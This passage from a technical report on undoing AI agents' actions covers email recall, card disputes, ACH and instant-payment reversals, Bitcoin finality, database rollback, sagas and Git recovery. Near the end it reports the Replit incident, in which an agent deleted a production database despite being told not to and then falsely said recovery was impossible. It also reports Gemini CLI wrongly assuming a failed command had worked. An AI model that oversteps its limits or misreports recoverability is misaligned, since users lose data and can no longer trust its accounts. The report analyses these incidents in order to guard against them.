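| Whose permission it needs | The manufacturer's administrator | The partner's administrator | The customer's |
| Window | 365 days by default | Microsoft's announcement gives none | Zero |
| Chance of success | Over 90%, by Microsoft's figure | Microsoft's announcement gives none | Depends on the customer's goodwill |
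| Read before the recall? | Yes | No | No |
| Result if the recall works as designed | The message disappears, but the colleague knows the discounts | The employee never sees the list | The message stays, and the customer reads it after the meeting |

The recall report would count the colleague's copy as a success, although the colleague read the list before the recall. That hardly matters, since a colleague in sales may well know the discounts already. The only copy the manager cannot remove is the customer's, which could do the most damage because the customer can use the list to demand a lower price.

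A single undo record for this tool call would hide these differences. The designer should keep one record per recipient, or rate the whole call by the copy that is hardest to recover. When each recipient reads the message also matters, so a training environment needs simulated recipients who open their mail at different times.

If the agent's tool had kept the message as a draft for half an hour, the manager could have deleted it at 10:20, before any of the three recipients received it. This would have worked for the Gmail address as well as for the colleague, and the manager wouldn't have needed anyone else's permission. But the hold would also have delayed every correct message the agent sends by half an hour.

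## When does a payment become final?

A payment is final once nobody can force the money back through the payment system that carried it. A card purchase can take months to become final, whereas an instant bank transfer becomes final within seconds. The payer can still ask for the money back, and an honest recipient may well return it, but that would be a new payment, which the recipient can refuse to make.

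The recipient of a payment loses the full amount if it is reversed, while the recipient of an email usually loses little if it is recalled. Card networks and bank transfer systems therefore have detailed rules on who may reverse a payment, for what reason and until when. Buyers and sellers have different rights under these rules, and an agent has only the rights of the party it acts for.

### The stages of a card payment

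A card payment involves two banks. The issuer gave the buyer the card, and the acquirer handles the merchant's card payments. A network such as Visa passes messages between them and works out what they owe each other. The table shows how the payment can be reversed at each stage.

| Stage | What happens | Who can reverse it | Until when | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The issuer approves the charge and sets the money aside | The merchant, by cancelling it (a "void") | Capture, or the end of the approval period | Usually none, but the buyer's money may stay blocked for some days |
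| Capture | The merchant submits the charge for payment, often in a daily batch | The merchant, by a void | The batch goes out, often the same evening | Usually none |
| Settlement | The issuer pays the acquirer, which pays the merchant | The merchant, by a refund, or the buyer, through a dispute | Refund: depends on the merchant's payment company. Dispute: usually 120 days | A refund often leaves the merchant without the original processing fee; a dispute usually adds another fee |
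| Refund | The merchant sends the money back as a separate transaction | Normally nobody, once it has gone out, without the buyer's agreement | No fixed limit | The whole amount, if the buyer won't pay again |
| Dispute | The issuer takes the money back for the buyer (a "chargeback") | The acquirer, by contesting the dispute for the merchant | Usually 30 days | Time to collect evidence, and a fee for whoever loses in arbitration |

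Online shops often authorise and capture a payment in one step, which leaves only a few hours to void it. A hotel may authorise the charge when a guest arrives and capture it when the guest leaves. Developers can use the gap between authorisation and capture like a delay on outgoing email. They can let an agent only authorise payments and leave the capture to a person or a timer, so that a wrong charge can be cancelled before any money moves.

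### The 120-day limit

Guides differ on how long a buyer has to dispute a card payment. The April 2024 edition of Visa's Core Rules gives time limits that depend on the reason for the dispute (Visa, 2024).

- For a duplicate charge, the issuer must open the dispute within 120 calendar days of the date on which the transaction was processed.
- If goods or services never arrived, the 120 days run from the processing date or from the last date on which the buyer expected to receive them. In the second case, the dispute must still come within 540 days of processing.
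- If the merchant obtained the authorisation with incorrect data, the issuer has 75 days.

The 540-day cap affects only purchases with a distant delivery date, which may be why some guides leave it out. Suppose a concert takes place 300 days after Visa processes the ticket payment. If the organiser cancels on the day, the buyer's bank has until day 420 to dispute the payment. For a cruise that departs on day 500, the same calculation gives day 620, but the cap moves the deadline to day 540.

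Gift cards have a shorter limit in one situation. If a shop sells another business's gift card with no expiry date and that business goes bankrupt, the 120 days always run from the processing date. In an example from Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language* (2021), a grocery shop sells a gift card for a spa, and Visa processes the payment on 1 November 2021. The last day for a dispute is 1 March 2022, even if the buyer had planned to visit the spa in summer.

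Some disputes also can't be filed before a certain date. If a merchant gave no delivery date, the issuer must normally wait 15 days after the purchase before disputing non-delivery. If a travel agency cancels a trip, the wait is 30 days from the cancellation. An undo record for a card payment therefore needs a start date as well as an end date.

The main limits appear to have stayed the same since 2024. Chargeflow, which sells dispute-handling software, still listed limits of 120 and 540 days in its 2026 guide.

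### How a dispute proceeds

A dispute over a processing error or a missing delivery can go through five steps under Visa's 2024 rules:

1. The issuer opens the dispute and takes the disputed amount from the acquirer.
2. The acquirer has 30 days to respond with the merchant's evidence. If it contests the dispute, it takes the money back.
3. The issuer has 30 days to try again, for example with new documents.
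4. The acquirer has 30 days to accept or refuse.
5. If it refuses, the issuer has 10 days to ask Visa to decide, which Visa calls arbitration.

These periods add up to 100 days. A dispute over a duplicate charge can therefore reach Visa as late as 220 days after the original transaction, and Visa still needs time to decide. A bank that misses a deadline loses the dispute, regardless of the evidence.

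The buyer may see the money return and then disappear again while the dispute continues. An agent that checks the account just after the money returns could wrongly report that it has recovered the payment. In fraud disputes, however, the issuer keeps the money while the acquirer argues its case, and returns it only if the issuer accepts the acquirer's evidence.

Arbitration is expensive for small purchases. According to Chargebacks911's *Visa Rule Changes*, the losing side's fee rose from $500 to $600 in April 2025. Appeals require an amount of at least $5,000 and evidence that was not available before.

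A bank that opens a dispute by mistake can withdraw it within three days if the other bank has not yet taken the next step. It cannot open a second dispute over the same transaction, with one exception for Visa's fraud monitoring programme. An agent that helps a customer fill in the dispute form should therefore check the reason carefully. The bank can sometimes change the reason later, but only if the original dispute was valid.

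### What the buyer and the merchant can do

A merchant's agent can refund a customer with one tool call, without the customer's permission or a reason that Visa recognises. A buyer's agent can only ask the merchant for a refund or ask the issuer to open a dispute, and the issuer decides whether the case meets Visa's conditions.

A merchant has no matching right to take money back from a customer. If its agent refunds $2,000 instead of $200, the merchant can't open a dispute against the customer. It has to ask for the $1,800 back or charge the card again with the customer's agreement, so a mistaken refund can be harder for the agent to undo than a mistaken charge.

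Visa's dispute conditions cover fraud, processing errors and failures by the merchant, such as not delivering the goods or sending something different from what it described. They do not cover a purchase just because it was unwise. If an agent buys a non-refundable flight to the right city in the wrong month, the airline has provided what the agent ordered. The customer also can't cancel and then claim non-delivery, because that condition excludes buyers who cancel before the date of the service.

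US Regulation E, which covers bank transfers and debit cards, does not treat a transfer as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it access to the account. The exception is when the consumer has already told the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. The regulation refers to a "person", so it is unclear how it applies to software. Even so, a customer who deliberately gave an agent a card and asked it to book flights would find it hard to argue that an unwanted booking was fraud.

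Using two undo routes at once can also refund the same payment twice. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Visa saw more cases in which both the travel agency and the airline or hotel refunded the same customer. It introduced the 30-day wait for cancelled travel partly to give agencies time to check for double refunds. An agent that requests a refund and opens a dispute at the same time could likewise recover the money twice, and its user would then owe the second amount back.

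### Bank transfers through the ACH network

US banks exchange batches of payments through the Automated Clearing House (ACH) network. In an ACH credit, the payer's bank sends money to the recipient, as when an employer pays wages. In an ACH debit, the recipient's bank collects money from the payer, as when an electricity company collects a monthly bill. The company or person that starts the payment is called the originator.

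An originator can try to undo a mistaken payment with a reversal, a second entry that moves the same amount the other way. Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement*, from the organisation that writes the network's rules, allows this only for certain errors:

- The originator sent the same payment twice.
- The payment went to the wrong recipient.
- The amount was wrong.
- The originator collected money earlier than intended, or paid it later than intended.
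- The payment was one of certain wage payments connected with an employee leaving.

The reversal must reach the receiving bank within five banking days after the original payment settles. Changing one's mind and failing to fund the original payment are not permitted reasons for a reversal, so a company that cannot cover its payroll may not reverse the wages.

A correct and timely reversal can still fail. According to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials*, the receiving bank does not have to process it, and may return it if the account holds too little money. If an agent pays $2,000 to a stranger who withdraws it the next morning, a reversal on day two will probably recover nothing. The undo record should list the five banking days as the time allowed for attempting a reversal, and mark the outcome as uncertain.

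A reversal takes money from someone else's account, so the account holder also has a way to undo it. A consumer's bank can return an improper reversal for 60 days after it settles, once the consumer has signed a statement. For a business account, the return must arrive by the second banking day. Nacha can fine an originator up to $500,000 per occurrence for wilful or reckless misuse that involves at least 500 entries, or several entries totalling $500,000. It can also order the bank to suspend the originator. An agent that runs a payroll and then reverses the whole batch as a precaution could do more harm than the original error.

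#### Returning an unauthorised debit

Some guides mention a 60-day right to get ACH money back. This right is separate from the five-day limit on reversals and applies when someone debits a consumer's account without permission. The consumer reports the debit to the bank, and the bank returns it. Business accounts generally have only two days.

The direction of a payment therefore matters as much as the network that carries it. If a household's agent sends a plumber an ACH credit for the wrong amount, the household has five banking days to attempt a reversal. If a company collects money by debit that the household never agreed to pay, the household has 60 days to dispute it, and the company has to prove that it had permission. But if the household authorised the agent to approve the debit and later regrets it, the 60-day right does not clearly apply.

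Returns also affect the company that collects the money, because Nacha limits that company's unauthorised returns to 0.5% of the debits it sends. If a merchant's agent starts collecting money from customers without proper permission, the merchant could breach that limit well before most of its customers complain.

### Instant transfers

FedNow is an instant payment service that the US Federal Reserve runs at all hours. It settles each payment separately within seconds, and the recipient can spend the money immediately. By summer 2026, about 1,800 financial institutions used it, reaching over half of US checking and savings accounts, according to PYMNTS's *FedNow Readies Cross-Border and Payment Request Pilots*.

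Settlement through FedNow is final. A sender who has made a mistake can only have their bank ask for the money back. The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2025) describe how this works:

1. The sender's bank sends a return request. It should do so within 60 calendar days of settlement, although requests that report fraud can come later.
2. The receiving bank should answer by midnight, Eastern Time, on the next business day. It can accept, accept in part, refuse or say that it is investigating.
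3. If it is investigating, it should give a final answer within 10 business days.
4. If it accepts, it sends the money back as a new FedNow payment.

The 60 days are therefore a recommended period for requesting the money back, and the sender has no right to it during that period. An undo record that listed "60 days" but omitted the receiving bank's discretion to refuse would make FedNow payments look easier to reverse than ACH payments. The Federal Reserve Banks issued a newer version of the procedures in April 2026, which may have changed these figures.

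The receiving bank sends its answer and the returned payment as separate messages, so an agent that reads only an "accepted" answer may report success before the money is back.

If the receiving bank needs to check a payment, it can accept the money before making it available to the recipient. It should then decide by the end of the next business day, and if it rejects the payment, it must return the money. The sender cannot request this delay, but the delay sometimes stops a suspicious payment before the recipient can spend it.

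#### Faster Payments in Britain

Britain's main instant payment system, Faster Payments, also doesn't let the sender cancel a completed transfer. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a sender who enters the wrong account number can expect the bank to make reasonable efforts to recover the money. If those efforts fail, the bank must, on written request, give the sender the information it has that could help in a legal claim.

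People who pay because a fraudster tricked them are in a much stronger position. Since October 2024, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator has required banks to reimburse most of these victims, up to £85,000 per claim, if they report the fraud within 13 months. The original payment stands, and the sending and receiving banks each pay half of the reimbursement.

The requirement protects individuals, very small businesses and small charities. It does not cover ordinary mistakes or disputes with a genuine seller. If a forged email leads a British customer's agent to send £1,500 to a fake landlord, the customer may get the money back. If the agent instead mistypes a digit and pays a stranger, the customer has to rely on the stranger to return the money or a court to order it, even though the agent used the same endpoint and lost the same amount.

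#### Bitcoin

Bitcoin has no bank or network operator that a sender could ask to cancel a payment. Computers called miners collect payments into blocks and add a new block to a shared record about every ten minutes. Before a payment enters a block, the sender can usually replace it with one that offers miners a higher fee and sends the money elsewhere. This gives an agent a few minutes to correct a mistake, but the correction can fail because miners might include the first version anyway.

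Once a Bitcoin payment is in a block, it becomes steadily harder to remove. In the 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin, its pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, calculated an attacker's chance of rewriting the record. An attacker with 10% of the network's computing power has about a 20% chance of catching up when the payment is one block deep, but less than 0.1% when it is five blocks deep. Because finality is a matter of probability, the recipient decides how many blocks to wait for before treating the payment as final.

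These percentages describe an attack that requires much more computing power than an ordinary sender has, so they don't measure the chance of undoing an honest mistake. For a payment already in a block, the undo record should list a voluntary return by the recipient as the only way to undo it. Even that may be impossible, because a Bitcoin address does not show who owns it.

Nakamoto wanted payments to be hard to reverse. He argued that reversible payments force merchants to ask customers for more information than they would otherwise need, and to accept some fraud as unavoidable. Buyers could protect themselves through escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the goods arrive. A developer can also set up escrow for an agent, but has to do so before the payment.

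### How much money comes back in practice

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) runs a process called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain, in which staff ask banks to freeze money that a victim has sent to a fraudster. According to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, the process covered 3,900 cases in 2025, and banks froze $679 million (58%) of the $1.16 billion that fraudsters had tried to steal.

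The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* gives separate figures for transfers to accounts within the United States. Subtracting these from the totals leaves the amount at stake in the international cases.

| | Cases | Amount at stake | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| International | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
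| All | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |

Banks froze a smaller share of the money in the international cases, which were also much larger, averaging about $1 million each. Because the percentages are shares of money rather than cases, a few very large transfers can change them a lot. In the 642 cases with victims aged 60 or over, where the average loss was about $100,000, banks froze about half the money.

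The FBI's examples show that recovering a payment depends heavily on whether the money is still in the first account. In August 2025, a couple buying a home sent over $449,000 to a fraudster who had impersonated their attorneys. Their bank and the real attorneys couldn't reach the receiving bank. When the FBI contacted it, the full amount was still in the account, and the bank put it on hold. In April 2025, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to a fraudulent account. The receiving bank already knew about the account from an earlier case and queried the transfer, which allowed the city's bank to recall the money.

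These figures are only a rough guide to the chance of recovering an agent's mistaken payment. Frozen money has not yet been returned to the victim, although the FBI's domestic fact sheet calls the 61% a "recovery rate". The process covered fewer than 1 in 250 of the million complaints the center received in 2025, and the FBI passes a case to the receiving bank only if it meets certain criteria. Victims who notice late or don't have the account details are therefore probably missing from the 58%. More than half of all reported losses involved cryptocurrency, where there may be no bank to freeze the money.

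Money sent by mistake could be easier or harder to recover than money lost to fraud. A supplier that is paid twice has no reason to move the money abroad within the hour, and it wants to keep its customer. But a bank has much less reason to freeze the account of a stranger who has done nothing wrong, and the FBI will not contact the bank on the sender's behalf. An environment designer who applies the 58% success rate to every mistaken transfer would probably underestimate recovery from known suppliers and might overestimate it from strangers.

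### A $2,000 payment made twice

Suppose an agent pays a $2,000 invoice for repairs to a company's office. The payment page times out, so the agent tries again, and both payments go through. On Thursday 5 November 2026, Visa processes both charges or, if the agent used a bank transfer, both transfers settle. The company's accountant notices the duplicate on Tuesday 10 November.

The accountant would first ask the repair firm for a refund. This is possible with all three payment methods and has no fixed deadline, and an honest firm will probably agree. The payment methods differ in what the company can do if the firm refuses or doesn't answer.

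| | Card (Visa) | ACH credit | FedNow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route without the firm's help | Dispute for duplicate processing | Reversal for a duplicate payment | Return request |
| Who starts it | The company's card issuer | The company, through its bank | The company's bank |
| Last day | 5 March 2027 | 13 November 2026 | 4 January 2027, as a guideline |
| What can stop it | Evidence that the charges were for separate purchases | Too little money in the firm's account, or the receiving bank declines to process it | A refusal by the receiving bank |
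| If the accountant notices on 16 November instead | Still available | Too late | The bank can still ask |

The ACH deadline falls on a Friday, eight days after settlement, because weekends and Veterans Day (11 November) are not banking days. If the company reviews its accounts only once a month, it will usually miss this deadline. The card's 120 days would cover three monthly reviews.

The outcome of the card dispute depends on what the two payments were for. Visa's *Duplicate Processing, Condition 12.6.1* advises merchants to contest such a dispute by showing that the transactions "are not for the same item or service". The repair firm cannot do that, because it issued only one invoice. If the agent had ordered a $2,000 laptop twice, the shop could produce two orders and two deliveries. The shop would probably win the dispute, leaving the company to rely on the shop's returns policy.

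With ACH, a duplicate payment is one of the errors that Nacha allows the company, as the originator, to reverse. With FedNow, explaining the reason for the mistake may help persuade the receiving bank to return the money, but the bank is not obliged to do so.

The company could also have prevented the second payment. Many payment services let a program attach a unique key to each request. If the program repeats the request with the same key, the service returns the result of the first attempt and does not charge again. An agent loses this protection if it retries with a new key or through a website that doesn't use keys, so it should first check whether the original payment went through.

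## What does a database rollback restore?

A change to a database becomes final at a point called the commit. Before the commit, a rollback returns the data to the values it had when the program began its changes. After the commit, a rollback does nothing, and anyone who wants the old values back has to recover them some other way.

A transaction is a group of changes that a database applies together or not at all. Suppose a shop moves five laptops from its warehouse to its store. The program sends BEGIN, subtracts five from the warehouse's stock, adds five to the store's stock and sends COMMIT. If the program crashes after the subtraction, the database discards that change, so the records still show the five laptops in the warehouse. If the program detects a mistake before committing, it can send ROLLBACK to discard both changes.

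### How a log makes rollback possible

A database can discard unfinished changes because it first saves what it needs to reconstruct the old values. SQLite, a small database built into many phone apps and web browsers, can do this with a file called a rollback journal:

1. SQLite locks the database so that no other program can start changing it.
2. It copies the original content of every page it is about to change into the journal. A page is a fixed-size block of the database.
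3. It changes the pages in its own memory, where other programs can't see them.
4. It makes sure that the journal is safely on the disk, and then writes the changed pages into the database.
5. It deletes the journal. The transaction commits at that instant.

If the power fails before the last step, SQLite finds the journal and copies the old pages back the next time a program opens the database. Once SQLite has deleted the journal, it has no old pages to copy back. The method also relies on the operating system to write data to the disk when SQLite requests it. SQLite's developers warn that some versions of Windows and Linux reportedly fail to do so, in which case a power cut can corrupt the database.

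MySQL, a database server that many websites use, keeps undo information for each row. According to *InnoDB Multi-Versioning*, part of the MySQL 8.4 manual, the server can discard the undo log for a new row as soon as the transaction that inserted it commits. For a changed or deleted row, it keeps the log until no open transaction could still need the older version. A deleted row therefore stays on the disk for a while with a deletion mark, but MySQL has no command to remove the mark after the commit. A colleague whose transaction started reading before the deletion may still be able to see and copy the old rows, but this isn't a reliable way to recover them.

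Even if a database kept old values after a commit, a simple rollback would be unsafe because other people may have used the new values. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) explains that if a second transaction reads what a first one has written, undoing the first means also undoing the second, which may already have committed. Databases normally avoid this by hiding a transaction's changes from everyone else until it commits.

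An unfinished transaction meets Waghmare and Sufi's three requirements for exact restoration. The log holds the prior state, the program that made the changes has the authority to discard them, and nobody else has seen the changes.

Even before the commit, a rollback can leave some changes in place. Many databases don't reuse the serial numbers assigned to rows that are rolled back, so a discarded order may leave a gap in the order numbers. A rollback covers only the database, so if the program emailed the customer during the transaction, the customer still has the email.

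### Savepoints and automatic commits

A program can discard part of a transaction by rolling back to a savepoint, a named position it set earlier. Suppose an agent is importing 10,000 customer records into a PostgreSQL database and sets a savepoint before each batch of 1,000. If the seventh batch turns out to be wrong, the agent can send ROLLBACK TO with the name of the last savepoint and keep the first six batches. The savepoints disappear when the transaction commits.

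Agents often have no open transaction to roll back. According to PostgreSQL's *BEGIN*, a page of the version 18.1 manual, the database by default runs each statement in its own transaction and commits it immediately if it succeeds. MySQL does the same by default. If an agent deletes rows in this mode and then sends ROLLBACK, the rows stay deleted. PostgreSQL issues a warning, but MySQL reports success, so an agent that checks only for an error could tell its user that it has restored the rows.

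Whether a deletion can be rolled back also depends on the software between the agent and the database. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, some client libraries send BEGIN and COMMIT automatically, so a deletion that can be rolled back through one tool may be final through another. The undo record therefore has to describe the tool as well as the database.

A developer can build a safer tool by splitting a deletion into two calls. The first begins a transaction, deletes the rows and reports how many it deleted. The second commits or rolls back. An agent that meant to delete 3 rows and sees that it deleted 40,000 can still discard the change. But the transaction keeps those rows locked while the agent decides, so other users may have to wait.

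Some statements end a transaction automatically. In MySQL 8.4, ALTER TABLE, which changes a table's structure, commits any open transaction before it runs. Suppose an agent begins a transaction, deletes last year's orders, adds a column to a table and then realises that it deleted the wrong year. ROLLBACK can't restore the orders, because adding the column has already committed their deletion. MySQL's *Statements That Cannot Be Rolled Back* also lists dropping a table or a database, and advises developers to keep such statements out of transactions.

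PostgreSQL can roll back most changes of this kind, including a dropped table. The Railway customer who accidentally destroyed the tables inside a volume in May 2026 was using PostgreSQL, so if the command had run after a BEGIN, a ROLLBACK before the commit would have restored them.

### Getting old values back after the commit

The simplest repair after a commit is a second transaction that writes the old values back. This works only if someone saved those values, which an agent can do itself by reading the rows before it changes them.

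Writing an old value back can erase a correct change that someone made in the meantime. Suppose an agent wrongly reduces the recorded stock of a laptop from 40 to 30, and a customer then buys one, leaving 29. Writing back 40 would erase the sale, whereas adding 10 would give the correct count of 39.

Gray describes the same method for database logs. If the log records the size of a change instead of the old and new values, the database can undo one transaction without disturbing another. IMS Fast Path, an IBM product, already relied on additions and subtractions giving the same result in any order, but Gray wrote that nobody knew how far the method could be extended. The method doesn't help with a customer's address, for example. Before restoring an old address, the agent should check that the current address is still the one it wrote. If it isn't, the agent should ask someone before changing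 it.

#### Point-in-time recovery

If nobody saved the old values, an administrator may still be able to rebuild the database as it was at an earlier time. PostgreSQL records every change in a write-ahead log before applying it to the data files. According to PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)*, the log is mainly for repairing the database after a crash, but administrators can also restore a backup and have PostgreSQL repeat the logged changes up to a time they choose.

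Pigsty's *How PITR Works*, a guide from a PostgreSQL distribution, lists three requirements for point-in-time recovery: a snapshot, the log of changes since then, and a target at which the replay stops. Without the target, PostgreSQL would replay the whole log, including the mistaken deletion, and delete the same rows again.

Restoring an entire database to an earlier time also removes every correct change made since. Suppose an agent deletes 200 customer records from a shop's database at 14:00, and nobody notices until 16:30, when the shop has taken another 900 orders. If the administrator restores the database to 13:59, the customer records come back, but the records of those 900 orders disappear, although the shop has already charged people for them. Other databases can lose changes too, because a PostgreSQL snapshot covers all the databases that one server manages.

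The administrator can keep the new orders by restoring the old state on a second server and copying back only the deleted customers' records. This takes more work. For instance, if some of those customers have since registered again, somebody has to merge their old and new records.

#### Time-travel queries

Some databases let users read old values directly. Gray describes this as "time-domain addressing", which was still largely experimental in 1981. The database keeps each value together with the period during which it was current:

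E: V₀ from T₀ to T₁, V₁ from T₁ to T₂, V₂ from T₂ onwards

A query about a time between T₁ and T₂ returns V₁. Gray gives the example of asking what a company's books looked like at the end of the year. Oracle's database and the data warehouses Snowflake and BigQuery now support such queries, but only for a limited period into the past.

A time-travel query doesn't change any data, so it doesn't put later work at risk. The shop's administrator could retrieve the customer table as it stood at 13:59, compare it with the current one and insert the missing rows.

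How far back either method can go depends on what the operator keeps. Point-in-time recovery can go back to the oldest stored backup if the log since then is complete. Time-travel queries work until the database discards the old versions. Customers can often change these retention periods, and some pay for longer ones, so an undo record should take the recovery window from the settings of the particular database.

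### Actions that a log cannot undo

Gray sorts actions into three classes according to what a system must do if a transaction fails:

- **Unprotected** actions need no undo. Writing to a temporary file is an example.
- **Protected** actions can be undone, and the system must undo them. Ordinary changes to a database belong here.
- **Real** actions cannot be undone once they have happened. Gray's examples include paying out cash from a machine and moving an aeroplane's wing surfaces.

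Gray illustrates the difference with the Greek myth of Theseus, who unrolled a ball of string as he walked into the Labyrinth. The string was his log, and following it back undid his entry but did not revive the Minotaur he had killed, because the Minotaur "was not a protected object".

In Gray's scheme, the commit is itself a real action. He counts ordinary message operations as protected, which makes sense for a system that can hold its messages until the commit. An email that has reached a customer's Gmail account is more like the cash.

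Since a system cannot undo a real action, Gray postpones it until after the commit. During the transaction, the system only records the planned action. It also gives the action a number so that it doesn't pay out the cash twice if it restarts after a crash. Payment services use unique keys in much the same way to prevent double charges.

An agent can postpone an action only if the rest of its task doesn't depend on the result. It can leave a thank-you email until the end, but if it needs a flight's booking number for a visa application, it has to book the flight first.

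### Sagas

An agent that books a flight, a hotel and a rental car can't put all three into one transaction, because each company commits the booking in its own database. Long transactions cause trouble even within a single database. Gray notes that the frequency of deadlocks, in which transactions wait for each other indefinitely, rises with the fourth power of transaction size, so doubling the size would make them 16 times as frequent.

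Gray proposed that each completed step leave behind the name and details of a compensating transaction, such as "cancel reservation". The larger operation would log these and run the compensating transactions if it failed. He suggested that, as a last resort, a compensating transaction might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

Garcia-Molina and Salem's saga, from 1987, applies this to a whole sequence. Each step T has a compensating step C, and commits as soon as it is done. The saga then ends in one of two ways:

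T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁ (with j smaller than n)

Either every step in a saga succeeds, or a step fails and the system runs a compensating action for each completed step, in reverse order. Other people can see and use the result of each step before the saga finishes, which a single transaction would prevent.

Suppose an agent books a flight for $420 and a hotel room for $300, and then learns that the rental firm has no cars left. The customer can't make the trip without one, so the agent cancels the room and then the flight.

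| Step | What the company commits | Compensation | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flight | The airline sells a seat for $420 | The agent cancels second, and the airline refunds $360 | A $60 fee, and a wait for the refund |
| 2. Hotel | The hotel reserves a room for $300 | The agent cancels first, and the hotel refunds everything | Two emails that may confuse the customer, and perhaps a guest whom the hotel turned away |
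| 3. Car | Nothing | None | The customer has no car and no trip |

The compensation worked as designed, but it did not restore the earlier situation. In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990), Korth, Levy and Silberschatz treat this as normal, since compensation leads to a consistent state that may differ from the one that would exist if the original transaction had never happened. When a customer returns goods, for example, the shop may already have ordered replacements from its supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. Whether to cancel the order, and whether to give cash or store credit, depends on the shop's policy, so no database can work out the right compensation from its log alone.

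Korth and colleagues also require a compensating transaction to finish once someone decides to start it. If the airline's website is down, the agent has to keep trying or hand the job to a person. The agent's repeated requests must not cancel anything twice.

The agent could have avoided the $60 fee by booking the car first, because it would have had nothing to undo when that booking failed. It generally makes sense to start with the step most likely to fail and end with the one most expensive to cancel. But a flight left until last may sell out in the meantime.

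Sometimes only part of a saga needs compensation. When a user changes the instructions, Zhai and colleagues' algorithm finds the earliest costly or irreversible step that conflicts with the new ones, keeps everything before it and tries to undo everything from there on. In simulated tasks such as arranging travel, this matched the quality of starting again while wasting about a fifteenth as many completed steps. But the algorithm also undoes later steps that still suit the new instructions. If the customer wants a different airline, the agent cancels a hotel it booked after the flight, even if the dates stay the same, and may pay an unnecessary fee.

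### Saving what an undo will need

In *CoAgent* (June 2026), Lyu, Zhang and colleagues build the undo into each tool before an agent can use it. Their system coordinates several agents that work on the same files, databases or servers. In one test, an agent repaired a faulty program while another copied the faulty version into a new release, and both reported success.

Locking everything an agent reads would prevent this, but agents read widely and take minutes to think. In ten test workloads, locking caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial and made two agents only 1.04 times as fast as running them one after the other. CoAgent lets the agents act at once and fixes their order in advance. If a change arrives out of order, the system can undo the later ones and apply them again in the right order. For that, it needs a reliable inverse for each change, so every tool has three parts:

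- **Prepare** runs immediately before the action and saves everything that the inverse will need.
- **Exec** performs the action.
- **Reverse** is a script that restores the earlier state, and the system can run it without consulting the agent.

CoAgent's prepare step must run before a command like DROP DATABASE, because afterward the database holds no record of what its rows contained. The step would save the database's structure and all its rows. For a very large database this could take hours, which an agent would have to weigh against the value of being able to undo the deletion.

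A second AI agent in CoAgent writes new tools as the working agents need them. Across 71 tasks of finding or repairing faults in running applications, it produced 25 tools. Twelve of these tools made changes, and each had a reverse script that could run. Lyu and colleagues do not report a separate test of how closely each script restored the earlier state, so the chance that a recorded undo would succeed is still unknown.

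CoAgent deletes the saved data when the agent's session commits, just as SQLite deletes its journal. If a user finds the mistake the next morning, the copy of the dropped database is gone. CoAgent is designed to keep concurrent agents from interfering with each other, which doesn't require the copy after the commit. To protect users from mistakes they notice later, a developer would have to keep the copy for days and pay for the storage.

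In CoAgent, the developer tags tools that send external email or make payments as unrecoverable, and the system does not run them until every agent earlier in the fixed order has committed. It then notifies the waiting agent that it may proceed. Gray treated real actions similarly 45 years earlier.

The tag is sensible for coordinating agents, because the system cannot wait for a bank to decide on a refund. It is too coarse for setting penalties, because it would put a card authorisation that a merchant can void the same afternoon in the same class as a FedNow transfer.

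### The Replit incident

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported on social media that an AI agent had deleted his production database. The agent belonged to Replit, a service for building software with AI, and Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts from Lemkin's posts that the agent then told him a rollback was impossible and the data was gone forever. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back.

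Vanlightly doesn't explain how the rollback worked. The deletion had already taken effect, so the rollback probably restored a saved copy rather than using the ROLLBACK command, which only undoes changes in an open transaction. An agent that considered only the command would be right that it couldn't undo the deletion, but could wrongly conclude that the data was unrecoverable. Lemkin's account doesn't show whether the agent made this error.

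An undo helps only someone who knows it exists. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have spent days rebuilding the data by hand while the saved copy neared the end of its retention period. Before telling a user that data is lost, an agent should check which backups the hosting service keeps, and say so if it can't find out.

An agent can also fail to repair damage because it is wrong about what happened. Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through typed commands, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent assumed it had worked. Each attempted move then destroyed a file. When the user asked for the files back, the agent searched for them in the folder that had never existed. Vanlightly therefore suggests keeping the means of recovery outside the agent, such as read-only backups that a person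 can restore.

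## What can be rolled back in code and deployed software?

Git, the program most developers use to record versions of their code, makes later recovery possible through commits, whereas a commit to a database ends the chance of a rollback. Each Git commit saves the tracked files as they are at that moment and refers to the commit before it, so older versions stay available. This protection weakens once other people have copied the code, and weakens further once the code is running and changing customers' data.

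### What Git keeps, and for how long

A branch in Git is a name that points to the latest commit in a line of work. Moving or deleting a branch changes only the pointer, and the commits it used to lead to stay on the disk for a while. Git also keeps a log of the positions a branch has had, called the reflog. Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery*, a chapter of the official Git book, shows how to use it:

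1. A developer with five commits runs `git reset --hard` to move the branch back to the third. The last two disappear from the visible history.
2. The developer runs `git reflog`, which lists the earlier positions, including the identifier of the fifth commit.
3. The developer creates a new branch at that identifier. The fifth commit refers to the fourth, so both are back.

If the log is gone too, `git fsck --full` searches the stored data for objects that nothing else points to and lists the lost commit as "dangling".

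Git's manual for version 2.55.0, dated 29 June 2026, gives the default periods. Git keeps a log entry for 90 days if the branch still contains the commit, but for only 30 days if it doesn't, as after a reset. Once no branch, tag or log entry leads to a commit, Git can purge it if it is more than two weeks old. The commit may already be that old when its log entry expires, so an undo record for a reset should list 30 days, not 44.

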